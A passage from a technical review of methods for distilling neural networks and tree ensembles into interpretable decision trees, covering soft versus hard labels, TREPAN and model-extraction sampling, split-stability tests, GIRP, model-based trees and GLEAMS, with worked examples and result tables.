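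Choosing the best of four variants for each data set makes distillation look more reliable than it was. The variant that searched for the architecture, temperature and loss weight together, and used the teacher throughout, did better than the ordinary logic network on ten data sets, worse on eight and the same on two. Its average gain was 0.2 points. Each of the other variants beat the ordinary network on nine to eleven data sets.

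Suh and Jha did not measure how often the student agreed with its teacher. On the Heart dataset, the best student scored 86.62% and its teacher 83.80%. They think this suggests that soft labels may partly act as regularisation, which reduces overfitting. The higher score is useful in a classifier, but a student that outperforms its teacher must disagree with it on some inputs.

### Hard or soft labels from the same teacher?

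Measuring what soft labels add to a surrogate tree means comparing them with the same teacher's hard labels, and none of these studies does this for a single tree. A rectified tree with $\alpha$ set to 1 trains on the true labels, not the teacher's top choices, and so does Biehler and colleagues' baseline.

The direct comparison between soft labels and the teacher's top choices uses neural students. On ImageNet, *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) reports 75.7% accuracy with soft labels and 75.4% with top choices. The 0.3-point difference is small, and a network can fit far more detail than a tree of depth 10.

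*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) uses students that are closer to an ordinary decision tree. The teachers are large networks that use a table's labelled rows to make predictions about it, and the main students are ensembles of up to 300 trees fitted to logits. Over 153 data sets, the best teacher raised one type of ensemble's average area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect ranking) from 0.872 to 0.882. But these students are too large to read, and the only test of hard against soft labels used neural students on five two-class data sets. Hard labels scored 0.863 in that test and the full mixture scored 0.829. The hard labels in the printed formula are again the true labels. The reported p-value of 0.004 is puzzling, because the named test cannot give a value below about 0.03 with five data sets.

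For its CART baseline, *MotherTree* (2026) draws a hard label for each training input at random from the teacher's probabilities and adds the relabelled inputs to the original data. A digit with probability 0.9 for class 7 and 0.1 for class 1 would get the label 1 a tenth of the time. In a node with many inputs, the shares of the drawn labels are close to the average soft label, so the tree should choose splits similar to those it would choose with soft labels. In a small node, a single draw per input adds noise that soft labels would avoid.

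The indirect evidence suggests that the teacher's top choices alone would provide much of the gain in accuracy. Soft labels helped most on problems with two or three classes, and a method without them did best on Connect-4. Fraud detection may be an exception, because the top choice is "not fraud" both for a transaction with a 40% risk and for one with almost none.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a surrogate. A better experiment would grow two trees of the same depth on the same inputs, one from the teacher's top choices and one from its soft labels, and compare both with the teacher on new inputs. The digits in the worked example suggest that the first tree could match the teacher's top choice more often, while the second could have a lower KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. The choice of labels would then depend on whether the reader wants to know which class the teacher picks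 or which classes it treats as similar.

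## Which inputs is the tree fitted to, and does another sample give another tree?

The lower nodes of a tree have little data to fit. If each question splits the inputs evenly, 1,000 training inputs leave about 31 for each node five levels down, and the algorithm must choose among all the features and thresholds using only those 31. A teacher can add data by labelling new inputs, including invented ones. The designer must then decide which inputs to invent, and a different random sample may give a different tree.

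### TREPAN's queries to the network

Craven and Shavlik (1996) built an algorithm called TREPAN around this idea in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle that returns a class for any input, so it works with any kind of classifier. It collects only hard labels.

Before choosing a split at a node, TREPAN gathers at least a set number of inputs there (1,000 in the experiments). It uses the training inputs that reach the node and generates the rest. To generate an input, it draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to all the conditions on the path from the root.

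Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives half of the inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.025. A node that receives a tenth and agrees on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first. If a size limit then stops the tree early, the splits it has are in the places where disagreement was most common.

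TREPAN's splits can combine several features. An $m$-of-$n$ split lists $n$ conditions and sends an input down one branch if at least $m$ of them hold, as in "at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and age over 60". The algorithm starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it has queried enough inputs to establish with confidence that at least 95% of those reaching the node belong to one class.

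Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer and limited the trees to 15 inner nodes. They trained C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, on the true labels.

| Data | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Inner nodes, C4.5 | Inner nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
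| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Its trees also had fewer nodes, but each node can hold several conditions. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155, but on promoters TREPAN's had about 24 and C4.5's had 11.

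The promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. The task has only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The three percentages in that row therefore imply that the tree was right on about 60% of the sequences the network got wrong, so it failed to reproduce most of the network's mistakes.

### Model extraction with a fitted distribution

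Drawing each feature separately ignores the relations between features. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) preserves some of these relations by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. The mixture describes the data as a set of clusters, each with a weight for how common it is and a bell curve for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster but can vary together across clusters, so a cluster of older patients can also have higher blood pressure than a cluster of younger ones.

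With this distribution, it is easy to sample inputs that reach a given node. The path to the node limits each feature $x_i$ to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$, either end of which may be infinite. If cluster $j$ has weight $\phi_j$ in the whole mixture, its weight at the node becomes proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_i \big(F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\big)$$

where $F_{ji}(a)$ is the share of the cluster's bell curve for feature $i$ that lies below the value $a$. The algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits. Suppose the data contain two equally common clusters of patients, with average ages of 30 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10 years in each. At a node for patients over 50, 2.3% of the younger cluster and 84% of the older one fall within the limits. About 97% of the invented patients there should come from the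 older cluster.

Breiman and Shang's 1996 "born-again" trees used rejection sampling, a more wasteful method that draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. At a node five levels down a tree that divides its inputs evenly, it discards 31 of every 32.

To choose a split, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm draws $n$ inputs at the node, asks the teacher for their classes and computes a Gini index weighted by the share of all inputs that reach the node. For a teacher $f$ and the conditions $C$ that lead to a node, this is

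$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C]$$

The gain from a question is $H$ at the node minus $H$ at each of the two new branches. The algorithm finds the best question for every leaf, splits the leaf with the largest gain, and repeats this until the tree reaches its maximum size. Like TREPAN, it favours nodes that many inputs reach.

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues fitted CART to the teacher's labels for the original training inputs. The extracted tree learned from the same teacher but was also fitted to invented inputs. The table gives F1 scores on test inputs, counting the teacher's labels as correct. The wine results come from a workshop version of the paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017).

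| Data | Inputs | Teacher | CART | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Wine origin | 178 | random forest | 0.890 | 0.938 |
| Wine origin | 178 | neural network | 0.905 | 0.913 |
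| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.820 | 0.842 |

The extracted tree also matched the teacher more closely in four regression tests and in every test on a control task. The largest gain in the table, 0.082, was on the smallest data set, which would make sense if CART did worse mainly because it had too few inputs. Some of the other gains are tiny, and the tables give no margins of error.

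### What the convergence guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples per node grows, their extracted tree approaches the "exact greedy tree", which the same procedure would build with unlimited data. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, with enough samples per node, the two trees agree on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of inputs with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the input distribution is bounded and continuous and that every node has a single best question.

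The theorem does not guarantee that the extracted tree approaches the teacher. A teacher might answer "yes" when exactly one of two independent features is high, with each feature high half of the time. Neither feature alone helps to predict the answer, so no first split has any gain. The greedy procedure stops at the root and is wrong for half of the inputs, however many it samples. The theorem excludes this exact tie, but a slight imbalance would break the tie and leave the first split almost as useless.

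The guarantee also applies to inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real ones, and it does not specify a sample size. Bastani and colleagues tested how quickly their trees became consistent as the sample grew by extracting ten trees for a forest that predicted diabetes risk. Corresponding nodes in two trees had the same feature and threshold 52% of the time on average with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% with 20,000. For the born-again method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

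### How a near-tie changes the reading

A tree algorithm picks the question with the best score, however small its lead. If two questions are nearly tied, chance differences between samples decide which one it picks. A different question at the root also changes which inputs go down each branch, and therefore which questions the algorithm picks further down.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained one random forest on 961 mammography records and kept it fixed. They then distilled it 100 times, each time using 1,000 generated inputs to choose a three-level tree. The most common tree appeared only 44 times. At least 64 of the trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27 on whether its margin was well defined. Readers of different trees could therefore disagree about which feature matters most in the same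 forest.

Some of this variation is only in the order of the splits. The most common tree splits on shape and then on the margin, while the third most common splits on the margin and then on shape. Their third-level splits also match, so both trees sort patients into the same eight groups. Counting distinct trees therefore exaggerates how much their predictions differ, but a reader who takes the top split to be the most important one could still be misled.

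Other near-ties occur because two features measure almost the same thing. In the same study, the most common tree for a breast cancer data set appeared only 11 times in 100. The data set's features included the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and any one of these largely determines the other two if the nucleus is roughly round.

A feature can also drop out of a small tree. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained a forest on each of ten random splits of a data set of student grades, then extracted a tree from each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. In the other three runs, the forest's average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20, but the tree did not show this difference. Both the forest and the sample changed from run to run, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

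### Testing whether a split is settled

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) keep generating inputs at each node until another sample would probably lead to the same split. They generate each input by adding Gaussian noise to the continuous features of a training input that reached the node, and occasionally moving a discrete feature to a neighbouring category. They also check that the result still satisfies the node's conditions. The teacher returns class probabilities, so they compute the Gini index from averages of soft labels, as in a rectified tree.

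The test compares the best split with each rival. Let $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ be the Gini indices after the best split and after a rival, where lower is better. With $n$ generated inputs, the difference between them has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ measures how much single inputs vary in their effect on the difference. A repeat of the experiment would have its own sampling error of the same size, which doubles the variance. The best split counts as settled against this rival if

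$$\hat g_2 - \hat g_1 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk that a new sample would reverse the choice, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. With many rivals, the method adds up the separate risks and requires the total to be below $\alpha$.

Suppose the gap is 0.002 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. With 1,000 inputs, another sample would have a 41% chance of putting the rival ahead. Reducing this to 10% takes about 33,000 inputs. If the gap were 0.02, about 330 would be enough, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. No number of inputs would settle an exact tie, so the algorithm stops at a maximum number per node and takes the current leader.

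Zhou and colleagues compared this method with one that draws a single sample, nine times the size of the training set, at the root and uses it for the whole tree. For each of eight data sets, they trained one random forest and approximated it 100 times with each method. The trees had six layers, and the test could use up to 500,000 generated inputs per node.

| Data | Distinct trees, single sample | Runs giving the most common tree | Distinct trees, with the test | Runs giving the most common tree |
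|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the data sets, the single-sample method gave a different tree every time. The test made the trees much more repeatable, although on half of the data sets no tree appeared in more than 30 of the 100 runs. A six-layer tree has up to 31 splits, and if each of the 31 had an independent 90% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only 4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues expect the single-sample method would do as well with as many inputs at every node. The test is useful because it shows which nodes need many inputs.

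None of this made the trees more faithful. The two methods and a plain CART tree all agreed with the forest on about 80% of its predictions. In a simulation whose true structure was almost a tree, agreement averaged 95% whether the maximum per node was ten thousand inputs or a million, but all 100 runs gave the same tree only when the maximum was a million. The 2024 journal version, *Approximation trees*, also reports that fidelity stayed the same as the maximum changed. A good agreement score therefore does not show that another sample would give the same tree. Even when the tree is repeatable, it can disagree with the teacher on about a fifth of inputs.

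Zhou and colleagues also developed a rule that stops splitting a node when the teacher's predictions within it vary no more than chance effects of the teacher's training data could explain. In a simulation with one true split, 497 of 500 trees split at the root and none split again. On two real data sets, the trees reached their maximum depth while the forest's predictions still varied by more than chance could explain. The rule needs an estimate of the teacher's sampling error, which was available for random forests but for few other methods.

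The test for splits has no such requirement. The journal version applied it to a small neural network with five hidden units, trained on breast cancer data. Allowing more generated inputs again reduced the number of distinct trees. With the single-sample method, trees fitted to the network were slightly more stable than trees fitted to a forest. The paper attributes this to the network's probabilities being close to 0 or 1.

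### Other ways to make a tree repeatable

Zhou, Xu and Hooker apply a similar test to whole trees. They treat trees that use the same features in the same positions as one structure, even if the thresholds differ, and increase the sample until the best structure is settled. With at most 100,000 generated inputs, the most common tree went from 44 to all 100 of 100 runs on the mammography data, and from 11 to 94 on the breast cancer data. In their comparison, the 2018 method failed to produce a stable tree on the breast cancer data. Its inventors had found one tree in 69 of 100 runs on breast cancer data, but with a limit of 500,000 inputs per node. Deeper trees are harder to stabilise with either approach because they allow many more structures and the best ones are closer together.

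A stable choice between two features can also hide the fact that they were nearly equal. In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) preserve this information by finding each important split 100 times, using fresh inputs. They adopt the most common choice and report how often each feature was chosen and how much the threshold varied. If radius were chosen 55 times and perimeter 45, a reader would know not to attach much importance to the choice between them. Lu and Lee do this only for the upper nodes that people are meant to read, and let an ordinary algorithm grow large subtrees below them.

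*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) fixes the order of the features in advance, so the sample doesn't determine which one goes at the top. It builds its tree from the answers of its teacher, a large language model that supervises a running system. New rules start shallow, and the method splits a rule only when one of the teacher's answers contradicts it. A rule must also be confirmed in more than one episode before the system relies on it. The fixed order makes the tree more predictable, but a feature's position no longer shows how important it is to the teacher.

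Forests and other ensembles of trees can be distilled into a single tree without sampling. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2020 algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the ensemble on every input. The algorithm needs a great deal of computation in the worst case. It also relies on the regions into which the ensemble's trees divide the input space, which an ordinary neural network does not provide.

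All the stability tests above keep the teacher fixed. That is appropriate for explaining one deployed network, but a tree that is stable for one teacher may reveal little about the underlying problem. Lu and Lee distilled two models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier that can also predict numbers). The most important features in the forest's tree were the neighbourhood's social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the support vector machine's tree, crime replaced pollution.

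### Stable under one distribution, wrong under another

A large sample shows which tree best fits the generated inputs, but those inputs may be unlike the real ones. Suppose a bank's network approves or rejects applicants based on their debts if they earn less than $100,000 and on their age if they earn more. Each criterion approves half of the applicants, independently of the other. Only 2% of real applicants earn more than $100,000, but the highest income is $1 million. If the designer draws incomes uniformly from zero to $1 million, 90% of the generated applicants are in the high-income group. A tree with one split will reliably split on age. It agrees with the network on 95% of the generated applicants but only 51% of the real ones.

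Lu and Lee's experiments contain a milder version of this problem. Their convergence proof assumes uniform sampling, which covers the whole range of every feature but also produces combinations that rarely or never occur. Two branches of the support vector machine's tree contained no real houses. The forest's tree predicted lower prices for large houses in poorer areas than for smaller houses in richer areas, but only 1.2% of the 506 real houses, about six, were in the first group. Lu and Lee recommend checking the share of real data at each node and consider uniform sampling suitable for fewer than about 20 continuous features.

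TREPAN's sampling keeps each feature's values realistic, but it can combine them in impossible ways, such as a nucleus with a large radius and a small perimeter. The mixture of Gaussians reduces this problem without removing it, and Bastani and colleagues call for more expressive input distributions. Real inputs with added noise usually stay closer to the data, but how close depends on the amount of noise. Zhou and colleagues set the noise variance to about 1/50 of each feature's range. Taken literally, this makes the noise relative to the range depend on the feature's units, with a standard deviation of 14% of the range for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 and 1.4% for one that runs from 0 to 100.

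Using only the training inputs avoids invented combinations but brings back the shortage of data. The journal version of *Approximation trees* compared the two options on two artificial problems by repeatedly resampling 1,000 training inputs. Approximation trees built with added noise were more repeatable and closer to the teacher than CART trees built on the resampled inputs alone.

Fitting the tree to inputs close to the real data suits a summary of how the network behaves in normal use, while a wider range of inputs may reveal what the network does in unusual cases. In either case, it is useful to check whether the tree agrees with the network on real inputs that weren't used to fit it. Zhou and colleagues found similar agreement on real test inputs and generated ones, which supports their choice of noise for those data sets.

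Control tasks need extra care because a controller's decisions affect which inputs it receives next. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their extracted tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree agreed on 83.8%. But when the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree scored 190.0 out of 200 and the CART tree only 35.6. Small errors can lead a tree into states that its teacher would not have reached and that were therefore missing from the training data. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with DAgger, a 2011 algorithm that repeatedly adds states reached by the tree, as well as states reached by the teacher, to the training data.

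### What carries over to images

These studies used tables of features and simple control tasks, not photographs. The test for a settled split should still work for images, because it needs only independent inputs and the teacher's outputs, but generating those inputs is much harder. If TREPAN drew each pixel separately, the result would look like static. A mixture of Gaussians with independent pixels would give an average image covered in static. Adding a little noise to a real photograph keeps it recognisable but does not produce new objects, poses or backgrounds.

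Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention two other possible sources of inputs, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that can produce realistic images. A tree fitted to these images would also depend on what the generator had learned to produce. Neither kind of network has a simple formula for producing only the images that reach a chosen node, so a designer might have to go back to generating images and discarding most of them.

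The tree could also need a very large number of images, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and many single-pixel splits would therefore be nearly tied. A six-layer tree with 31 splits and up to 500,000 inputs per split could require 15.5 million generated images, not counting discarded ones. Lu and Lee caution that one tree for the whole model may be an inefficient way to interpret a large deep network, and they designed their method for smaller models trained on about a thousand examples.

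## How do partition methods divide the inputs into regions?

Partition methods divide the input space into regions where the model behaves in one simple way, so that a short description covers every input in a region. This aim differs slightly from that of a tree that imitates a network, which has to reproduce the network's outputs. The regions depend on how a method defines simple behaviour. It may require that the same variables drive the predictions throughout a region, that one linear formula fits the predictions, or only that the predictions have similar values.

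### Splitting where a variable's contribution changes

*Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka, 2018) starts from local explanations. For each input, an attribution method estimates how much each variable raised or lowered the model's score. These estimates fill a table with one row per input and one column per variable. The paper's algorithm, GIRP, summarises the table as a single tree.

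Each split asks about the value of a variable, such as whether a photograph contains a sofa, but the split's score depends on that variable's contributions. Suppose a question about variable $i$ divides the inputs into groups $S_L$ and $S_R$, and $c_j^i$ is the variable's contribution to the score of input $j$. The split's score is the difference between the two average contributions:

$$G = \frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{j \in S_L} c_j^i - \frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{j \in S_R} c_j^i$$

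GIRP tries every available question, keeps the one with the largest absolute value of $G$, and repeats the search within each group. It stops at a maximum depth or when another split would make a group too small.

The table below gives invented contributions to a network's "living room" score for six photographs. The sofa's contribution is zero in photographs without a sofa, because there is no sofa to alter.

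| Photograph | Sofa? | Sofa's contribution | Fireplace? | Fireplace's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.40 | yes | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.35 | no | 0 |
| C | yes | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| D | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| E | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| F | no | 0 | no | 0 |

The sofa contributes 0.35 on average in photographs that contain one and nothing in the others, so splitting on it scores 0.35. Splitting on the fireplace scores 0.45, so GIRP splits on the fireplace, although this only separates photograph A from the other five. The formula averages each group separately and ignores how many inputs the group contains. A regression tree's criterion in effect multiplies the squared difference between the averages by the two groups' shares of the inputs. That would give 0.031 for the sofa and 0.028 for the fireplace, so a regression tree would split on the sofa. GIRP has to rely on its minimum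 node size to prevent splits that isolate very few inputs. If every group must hold at least two photographs, the fireplace split is not allowed and GIRP splits on the sofa.

A tree grown this way will contain some splits that arose by chance, so GIRP prunes it. It repeatedly removes the subtree whose splits have the lowest average strength until only the root is left, which produces a series of smaller and smaller trees. To choose among them, GIRP recomputes every split's difference on inputs it had set aside. A difference in the same direction as in training adds to the tree's total, one in the opposite direction subtracts from it, and GIRP keeps the tree with the highest total. A split that scored 0.20 in training and 0.01 on the new inputs still adds to the total, so the rule is better at removing splits that reverse direction than splits that hardly matter.

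GIRP is not distillation, because it trains no student on soft labels and its splits are not chosen to predict the network's outputs. Unlike DarkSight, it can therefore separate two photographs with identical soft labels if different variables drove the predictions. But each tree explains the score for only one class, so Yang and colleagues needed four trees for four kinds of room, and no single tree shows which rooms the network treats as alike.

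### A scene network, a text classifier and a hospital model

Yang and colleagues tried GIRP on three models, including a deep residual network trained on Places365 photographs to classify scenes. For this network, they used 400 validation images, 100 each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. They used a separate network to divide each image into labelled parts such as "bed" and "floor". They then disturbed the parts with noise, recorded the changes in the scene network's scores, and fitted a sparse linear model to estimate each part's contribution.

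Each tree first split on a sensible object: cabinet for kitchens, sofa for living rooms, bed for bedrooms and toilet for bathrooms. Images with a sofa, a cushion and a fireplace reached an accuracy of 0.958 for "living room", and those with a cabinet, a stove and a dishwasher reached 1 for "kitchen". These figures may be based on few images, since a node needed only 20. For example, 23 correct images out of 24 would give an accuracy of 0.958.

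The text classifier, a random forest of 500 trees rather than a deep network, separated articles about Christianity from articles about atheism with 92% test accuracy. The most important words in the GIRP tree were "Posting", "rutgers" and "com", which have little to do with either subject, while "God" and "Christians" appeared only lower down. The forest had apparently learned accidental features of these newsgroup messages. Test articles from the same source share those features, so the high accuracy did not reveal the problem. Research on LIME had already found such words in individual articles, and the tree showed that they mattered across the whole collection.

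The third model was RETAIN, a recurrent neural network that predicts death in intensive care from a patient's past diagnoses and itself estimates how much each diagnosis contributes. The strongest split was on palliative care within the past month, which was associated with a mortality of 85.3%. Jaundice around the time of birth appeared to protect patients. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable because such jaundice is rarely fatal, but the diagnosis applies to newborns, so the split may simply separate babies from adults.

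Retraining RETAIN on a different sample of the data also changes its contributions. Yang and colleagues judged that a global tree would still make sense, but they show one tree from one trained network, so it remains unknown whether retraining would change the tree.

In all three cases, the evidence is that the tree looks reasonable or exposes something suspicious. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the tree's fidelity and do not know how much the omitted details matter to the model. One could test fidelity by assigning each leaf the network's average soft label and comparing it with the network's outputs on new inputs. But GIRP does not choose its splits to match those outputs, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

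The tree also depends on the attribution method, since different methods can produce different values for the table. To reduce these differences, *GRANITE* (2026) divides the feature space into regions, for example with a decision tree, and computes each explanation using only the data within one region.

Another weakness is that the split score considers only the contributions of the variable being split on. Suppose a bank's model gives each member a score equal to their balance minus the average balance, and gives everyone else the negative of that amount. Membership raises the score for half of the members and lowers it for the other half, so its average contribution is about zero. The same is true of non-members, so the split score for membership is close to zero. Yet splitting on membership makes the model simple, because a straight line then describes each group exactly.

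### Trees with a formula in each leaf

Model-based tree methods search for splits of this kind. Each leaf holds a small model, usually a linear formula such as "score = 2 + 3 × income − age", instead of a constant prediction. The method splits a region when one formula doesn't fit all of it. A model-based tree needs only two leaves to follow the bank's two sloping lines, while an ordinary regression tree would need many.

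Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms that build such trees. SLIM tries every threshold of every feature, fits a formula on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. A feature with many different values offers more thresholds, so it has more chances of winning by luck. The other three reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before they look for a threshold:

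| Algorithm | How it chooses the feature | How it chooses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | lowest error over all features and thresholds | same search |
| GUIDE | tests whether the signs of the formula's errors depend on a feature or a pair of features | search within that feature |
| MOB | tests whether the best coefficients shift as a feature increases | search within that feature |
| CTree | tests whether the errors' pull on the coefficients is associated with a feature | another statistical test |

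The comparison used simulated data, with 1,000 training inputs and 500 test inputs in each of 100 runs. The trees had a maximum depth of 6 and at least 50 inputs per node. They learned the predictions of two kinds of teacher: a linear or additive model that contained the right terms, and XGBoost, an ensemble of trees.

Three artificial functions tested different kinds of interaction. In the "smooth" function, $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$, the slope of $x_2$ rises gradually from 1 to 7 as $x_3$ goes from −1 to 1, so no small set of linear regions can match it exactly. In the "subgroup" function, the slope of $x_2$ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two yes-or-no conditions on $x_3$ and $x_1$. The "mixed" function combines both kinds of interaction. The table gives the results for the XGBoost teacher when the algorithms could split most freely. Fidelity is $R^2$ on test inputs.

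| Algorithm | Smooth: leaves | Smooth: fidelity | Subgroup: leaves | Subgroup: fidelity | Mixed: leaves | Mixed: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 14.8 | 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 | 14.5 | 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 0.991 | 14.6 | 0.977 | 14.9 | 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 0.990 | 13.5 | 0.956 | 15.1 | 0.974 |

The algorithms differ clearly only on the subgroup function. SLIM and GUIDE found four regions in every run. MOB and CTree made 86% and 98% of their splits on $x_2$, the variable whose slope changes, and missed the simple rule that explains the change. Their trees had more than three times as many regions but matched the teacher less closely. SLIM's result depends partly on the teacher. With an additive model as teacher, its trees for the same function averaged 8.6 regions and ranged from 4 to 16.

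On the smooth function, most of the regions added very little fidelity. A stricter stopping rule cut SLIM's trees from 14.3 leaves to 2.3, and fidelity fell only from 0.991 to 0.963. A reader would probably prefer the smaller tree. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that models with explicit terms for pairs of features may suit smooth interactions better than any tree.

Stability was measured with the Rand index, which compares how two trees group the same inputs. The index is the share of all pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same region or both trees separate. Suppose one tree groups four inputs as AB and CD, and another groups them as ABC and D. Both trees put A and B together and separate D from A and B, but they differ on the other three pairs, so the index is 0.5. Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order but produce the same groups score 1, whereas a count of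 distinct trees would treat them as different.

For trees with the same number of leaves, MOB and CTree were generally more stable than SLIM and GUIDE on the mixed function. They were also more stable on the smooth function when the teacher was XGBoost and the trees were small. On the smooth function, SLIM's trees had 8 to 17 leaves and MOB's had 11 to 15. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB or CTree when numerical features interact smoothly.

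Putting a more flexible model in each leaf can shrink the tree. On a function with curved effects, SLIM needed 19.8 leaves on average with linear formulas, and 61% of its splits only approximated those effects. It needed 3.6 leaves with quadratic terms and fewer than two with smooth curves. The smooth curves have to be read as graphs because they have no short formula.

In another experiment, Herbinger and colleagues added six irrelevant features to the smooth function. When the trees learned from a linear teacher's predictions, none split on an irrelevant feature in 250 runs. When they learned directly from the noisy data, 7% of SLIM's trees and 10% of GUIDE's did. This fits the idea that a teacher helps by removing noise, but the test was easy because the teacher contained only the right terms, so its predictions could not depend on the irrelevant features.

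None of these teachers was a neural network, and the main functions had only three or four variables. A linear formula is easy to read when it has four coefficients, but not when it has one for each of 784 pixels. A classifier would also need a formula for each class in every region.

### GLEAMS and its running total

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) uses one model-based tree to give both local and global explanations. It queries the model on a single set of points, spread evenly over the whole range of every feature, and then grows a tree with a linear formula in each leaf. To explain a prediction, it finds the leaf that contains the input and reads the coefficients of that leaf's formula, whereas LIME generates 5,000 new inputs for every prediction it explains. The leaf's boundaries also show where the explanation holds, which LIME leaves unclear.

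The splitting test is a variant of MOB's. GLEAMS fits one linear formula to all the points in a region, sorts the points by one feature, and adds up the errors from left to right. More exactly, each point contributes its error, followed by its error multiplied by each of its features. For sorted points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with outputs $y_i$ and fitted values $\hat y_i$, the running total after $m$ points is

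$$B_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (y_i - \hat y_i)\,(1, x_i)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error. Least squares makes these sums zero over the whole region, so the total starts and ends at zero. A large value in between means that the formula errs in one direction on the left and in the other on the right. GLEAMS measures the size of the total by adding the absolute values of its entries. It splits on the feature with the highest peak, at the position of that peak.

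Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 up to $x = 3$ and 1 from $x = 4$. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.26. The last column leaves out the constant factor in front of the sum.

| $x$ | Model's output | Line's value | Error | Size of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
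| 5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.14 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The peak is after the third point, so GLEAMS splits exactly at the jump.

The test does less well with a bend. Take the V-shaped function $f(x) = |x|$, with points spread evenly from −1 to 1. The best line is flat at 0.5. Up to a constant factor, the size of the running total at a position $t$ between −1 and 0 is

$$\frac{t^3}{3} - \frac{t^2}{4} - \frac{t}{2} + \frac{1}{12}$$

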